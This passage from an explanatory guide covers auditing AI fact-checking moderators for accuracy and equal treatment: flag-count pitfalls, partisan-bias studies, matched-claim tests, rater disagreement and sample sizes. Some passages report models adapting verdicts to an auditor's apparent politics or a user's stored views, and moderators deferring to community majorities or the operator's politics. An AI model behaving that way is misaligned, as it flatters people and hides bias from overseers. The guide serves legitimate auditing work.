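Appeals alone will miss most errors. If the moderator in the scale example removes 196 legitimate posts and one author in ten appeals, reviewers will restore about 20 posts and leave about 176 down. When an appeal succeeds, reviewers should therefore recheck every post that the moderator removed for the same reason, in every group. People who reported a post that stayed up should also be able to appeal, so that appeals don't all push towards leniency.

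To reopen old cases, the moderator has to keep a record of each claim, the verdict, the date, the evidence and the response. When new evidence changes a verdict, the moderator should explain in the updated label what changed, so that readers don't mistake the update for a response to pressure.

When the original verdict was wrong, the notice should admit it. An operator in Facebook's position in May 2021 could have written:

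> In February we removed your post, which said that the coronavirus was man-made. The evidence didn't settle that question, and we were wrong to treat your claim as false. We have restored the post and cancelled the penalty on your account.

A moderator should not change a verdict just because many members appeal it. Five hundred members who insist that voting is on Wednesday may all have read the same rumour. But if one of them links to a new announcement on the election office's website, the moderator should check it immediately and, if it is genuine, correct its notice in every group.

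## Auditing a moderator for accuracy and equal treatment

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but an operator needs an audit to learn whether a moderator is accurate and treats communities equally. The audit checks a sample of the moderator's decisions against answers that people worked out separately. Public arguments about bias usually rely instead on the number of posts the moderator flags in each community, which can make a fair moderator look biased or hide real bias.

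### Why flag counts mislead

Suppose communities A and B each publish 1,000 posts, of which 10 percent are false in A and 4 percent in B. In both communities, a moderator catches 90 percent of false posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of legitimate ones. It flags 108 posts in A (90 false and 18 legitimate) and about 55 in B (36 false and about 19 legitimate). Members of A can truthfully say that the moderator flags them about twice as often as members of B, even though it treats both communities equally.

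Now suppose another moderator flags 72 posts in each community:

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 63 of 100 | 36 of 40 |
| Legitimate posts flagged | 9 of 900 | 36 of 960 |
| Total flags | 72 | 72 |

The totals are equal, but this moderator wrongly flags 3.75 percent of B's legitimate posts and only 1 percent of A's. It also misses 37 percent of A's false posts and 10 percent of B's. An operator who responded to A's complaints by adjusting the moderator until the totals matched could easily produce these unequal error rates.

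### The dispute over conservative accounts

American conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more than they punish liberals. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study in *Nature* that tested this claim on 9,000 Twitter users. In October 2020, half had shared #Trump2020 and half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

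If the people who judged which sites were low-quality leaned left, their ratings could have the same bias as the suspensions. The researchers first used ratings of 60 sites by eight professional fact-checkers, then ratings by a politically balanced group of 970 ordinary Americans. The difference remained with the balanced group's ratings, and it also remained when they counted only the Republicans' ratings, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The balanced group rated the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* fairly high, so it wasn't simply marking down outlets that conservatives read.

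Using politically balanced raters is a good response to the charge of partisan bias, but it can't remove every doubt about the ratings. People may distrust a site just because they haven't heard of it, and a site with a poor reputation can publish a true story. The researchers also didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account. They concluded only that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, and they didn't rule it out.

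Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead of news sites, using 218,382 English-language notes that X users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60 percent of these notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 that earned helpful status, the share was 70 percent, or 2.3 for every one on a Democrat's post. Republicans weren't posting more than Democrats, according to a random sample of about 474,000 posts.

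Left-leaning volunteers might still have written more notes about Republicans. A bridging algorithm can block an unfair note but can't supply a missing one on a Democrat's post. But 10.4 percent of the notes on Republicans' posts earned helpful status, compared with 6.8 percent of those on Democrats' posts. If volunteers had been targeting Republicans with weak notes, the notes on Republicans' posts should have failed more often.

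Other research suggests that volunteers' choices are somewhat uneven. *Request a Note* (2025) studied 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Posts by right-leaning authors had about 11 percent higher odds of getting a note than posts by left-leaning authors, after adjustment for how misleading GPT-4.1 judged the posts to be. That difference is far too small to explain a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But the requested posts weren't a neutral sample, because people who request notes disproportionately target Democrats, as Chuai and colleagues point out.

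The raters don't seem to favour left-leaning sources either. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that citing a left-leaning source reduced a note's perceived helpfulness by 1.3 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for a right-leaning one.

This evidence suggests that Republicans on X posted more misleading content in this period, though the exact ratio is uncertain. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, published in Tech Policy Press, makes a similar argument about platforms in general. But an operator can't use these studies to defend its own moderator, which could treat a community unfairly even if that community posts more falsehoods.

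Counting how often a moderator rules against each side can't show whether a difference comes from bias or from one side posting more false claims. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison of fact-checks. An operator is better placed than outside researchers to tell which, because it can sample from all the posts on its platform, including those that nobody flagged.

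### Matched claims

The most direct test of equal treatment uses pairs of claims that differ only in which side they favour. For example, the operator can invent a town where burglaries rose until October and the mayor cut street lighting in November. One test post says that the Democratic mayor's lighting cuts caused the rise, and the other says the same of a Republican mayor. The moderator gets the same dates and figures with both posts, and it should reject both because the cuts came after the rise. If it calls one "false" and the other "missing context", it is applying different standards.

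Real claims are harder to match because the evidence on the two sides is rarely equally strong. Before using a real pair, the operator should ask people from both sides whether the two claims are comparable.

The operator can also keep the claim the same and change who posts it. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) did this in *From Leniency to Suspicion* with 800 fact-checked claims and seven commercial models. They changed only the poster's job, for instance from accountant to line cook. None of the models treated a claim as more doubtful when the poster had a lower-status job.

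AlDahoul and Zaki included two controls. They varied the poster's star sign to measure how much irrelevant details change the answers, and they gave some posters a record of two false posts to check that the test could detect a reaction to the poster. Every model reacted to the record on the main measure, which for most models was a rating from 0 to 100. But when the models had to answer "true" or "false", the record barely affected three of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. An audit that recorded only one-word verdicts could therefore miss a small bias.

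Equal treatment didn't make the models accurate. Given only the text of a claim, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini called about 70 percent of the true claims false.

In a secondary test on open models, AlDahoul and Zaki labelled the people posting "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Training made two models more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats and had the opposite effect on a third. Because the effect differed between models, an operator has to test the one it uses.

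Another test, used in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), swaps the labels that mark sources as reliable or unreliable but leaves the evidence unchanged. Under the paper's standard, a model may become less confident or ask to search further, but it shouldn't change its verdict. An operator could swap the names of left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers in the same way.

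### A reference set that keeps disagreement

To measure accuracy on real posts, the operator needs a reference set of posts that people have already judged. The set should include posts the moderator didn't flag, because a sample of only flagged posts would leave out the falsehoods it missed. Raters from each community should search for evidence before judging a post. The operator then records what the evidence shows about each post and how raters in each community were split.

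Many datasets keep only the majority's answer, assuming that everyone else made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested that assumption on posts that raters had classified as hateful or merely offensive, highlighting the words behind their choice. Pairs who disagreed about the label highlighted the same words about as often as pairs who agreed, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The raters who disagreed had apparently read the posts carefully but differed on when an offensive post becomes hateful.

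Such differences can correlate with political views. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, raters' ideology was most strongly associated with their use of the label "speculation". "Missing context" probably has the same problem, since it also depends on a judgment about what readers will conclude.

For labels like these, the operator can compare the moderator's confidence with the raters' split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes one measure, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of percentages. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose "missing context" and 40 percent choose no label. A moderator that is 70 percent confident in "missing context" is off by 0.1 on each answer, for a distance of 0.2. If it were completely certain of "missing context", the distance would be 0.8.

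This measure is unsuitable for settled facts. The county's records show that Spencer Pratt received votes in the disputed Los Angeles update, and a moderator shouldn't be only half sure of that just because half the raters deny it. For an open question, the correct answer in the reference set is "unsettled", and for a value dispute, any verdict of "true" or "false" is an error.

Raters make mistakes too, and small error rates matter when falsehoods are rare. If 4 percent of a community's posts are false and raters also label 2 percent of the legitimate ones as false, the measured base rate will be about 6 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) estimates how often raters err by comparing junior fact-checkers' labels with the labels agreed after senior colleagues reviewed them. An operator can make the same comparison on a small part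 of its reference set.

### Error rates and refusals

For each community, the operator should calculate the share of legitimate posts the moderator wrongly flags and the share of false posts it misses, because overall accuracy can hide both. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used a set of fact-checked statements in which 62 percent of the Republicans' statements and 44 percent of the Democrats' were false. A model that called every statement false would be 62 percent accurate for Republicans and 44 percent for Democrats. It would appear to serve Republicans better, even though it would reject every true statement from both parties.

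The operator also has to measure error rates separately for each type of claim. Suppose a moderator wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate posts about statistics and 5 percent of those about causes, whoever writes them. If posts about causes make up 80 percent of one community's legitimate posts and 20 percent of another's, and the rest are about statistics, the moderator will wrongly flag 4.2 percent of the first community's legitimate posts and 1.8 percent of the second's. The operator should then improve how the moderator handles causal claims, which would help both communities, instead of making it more lenient towards one of them.

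A moderator can keep its error rate low by declining to rule. Suppose it examines 100 plainly false claims from each of two communities. It wrongly approves three from each, but declines to rule on 40 from the first community and 10 from the second. That leaves 43 falsehoods uncorrected in the first community and 13 in the second.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to rule on a claim. ChatGPT 3.5 gave no verdict on 1 to 8 percent of claims in an earlier study that *(Fact) Check Your Bias* cites, whereas Llama 3.1 declined on nearly half. The operator should count refusals separately for settled claims and open questions, since declining to rule on an open question is correct.

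### How many posts an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss a real difference between communities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates in two communities. The number of posts needed from each is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap and a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap when there is none.

The operator needs about 1,140 legitimate posts from each community to detect a gap between wrongful flag rates of 2 and 4 percent. Higher error rates vary more from sample to sample, so detecting a gap of the same size between miss rates of 10 and 12 percent takes about 3,840 false posts from each. If only 4 percent of a community's posts are false, raters would have to check about 96,000 random posts to find that many. The operator can save work by sampling more heavily from reported posts, but reported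 falsehoods may be easier or harder to judge than unreported ones.

Matched claims need a smaller sample because the two claims in each pair are equally difficult. Suppose the moderator wrongly flags only the left-leaning claim in 1 percent of pairs and only the right-leaning one in 3 percent. The gap is again two points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions.

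An audit that rewords each of 100 claims ten times has fewer than 1,000 independent tests, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Miller found that the margin of error on one reading test tripled once the calculation allowed for related questions. An operator with the same problem would need about nine times as many questions to regain the lost precision.

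Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the operator compares 20 types of claim and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, it should expect about one apparent bias by chance. It should decide in advance which comparisons matter most and retest any surprising result on new posts.

### Consistency across users, wording and versions

The audit should test the moderator as users meet it, including its instructions, search tools and any stored information about the user, which can change the sources it cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models questions about the 2026 midterm elections and kept the search results fixed, but varied a short note about the user that the system had supposedly saved. When the note said that the user distrusted mainstream media, the models cited sources of misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 percentage points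 more often. A note identifying the user as a Republican moved citations to the right.

An operator can test for equal treatment by posting the same question from accounts with different histories. The verdict should stay the same, a standard that *ConsistencyAI* (2025) applies to factual answers for different demographic groups. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models may also adapt to an auditor's apparent politics, so the operator should send the test posts through the ordinary reporting system.

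The same claim should also get the same verdict when it is reworded or translated. Fluent speakers need to check the translations first, because a change from "may cause" to "causes" can justify a different verdict. The auditor should run each test several times at the model's normal settings. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

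The operator should repeat the audit whenever the model changes and record the exact version each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a useful check that compares two runs of the same version. If those two runs differ as much as the old and new versions do, the audit hasn't shown that the update changed anything.

Using another model to grade the moderator's explanations can introduce a new bias. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias' political neutrality, found that the choice of model judge substantially affected the results. The operator should use several models as judges and have people check a sample of their grades.

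### Appeals by community

Successful appeals can reveal unequal treatment, but the share of appeals that succeed is misleading in the same way as the number of flags. In the opening example, 18 of the 108 posts the moderator flagged in A were legitimate, as were 19 of the 55 it flagged in B. If every author appealed and reviewers made no mistakes, 17 percent of appeals would succeed in A and 35 percent in B. B would seem to be treated twice as unfairly, even though the moderator had wrongly flagged 2 percent of legitimate posts in both communities.

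The operator should therefore compare successful appeals with the number of legitimate posts in each community. It also has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, because members who distrust the platform may not bother to appeal.

### Common failures and their signs

A moderator that treats every dispute as open will correctly reject an obvious falsehood, such as a wrong voting date, but answer "experts disagree" when someone asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. The operator can detect this by comparing how often the moderator refuses to give a verdict on settled claims that divide the raters and on settled claims that don't. If the evidence is equally strong but the moderator refuses much more often on the divisive claims, it is responding to the disagreement instead of the evidence.

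Another moderator may defer to the majority in each community. Its verdicts will please members, so few will appeal and the problem will stay hidden. The operator should put the same post in groups with opposite views, such as the church group and the student group, and compare the verdicts. The verdicts should match, even if the groups' rules justify different responses.

If a moderator follows the operator's politics, the matched claims will show a gap that shrinks or disappears when the auditor replaces the operator's instructions with neutral ones. Errors may also cluster around posts about the operator, its owner or its political allies. An operator has little reason to look for this failure, so an outside auditor should choose the test claims and keep them private until the audit ends.

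A moderator that relies on outdated facts makes confident errors about recent changes, as when AI note writers treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term. The operator should test the moderator on claims whose correct answer has changed recently, such as who holds an office or when a town votes. If the moderator gets older facts right and these wrong, it is probably relying on its training data or old search results.

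The reference set can become outdated too. If an election office really does move voting to Wednesday, auditors using the old answers will count the moderator's correct verdict as an error. Each answer therefore needs a date and a source, and someone should check it again before the next audit.
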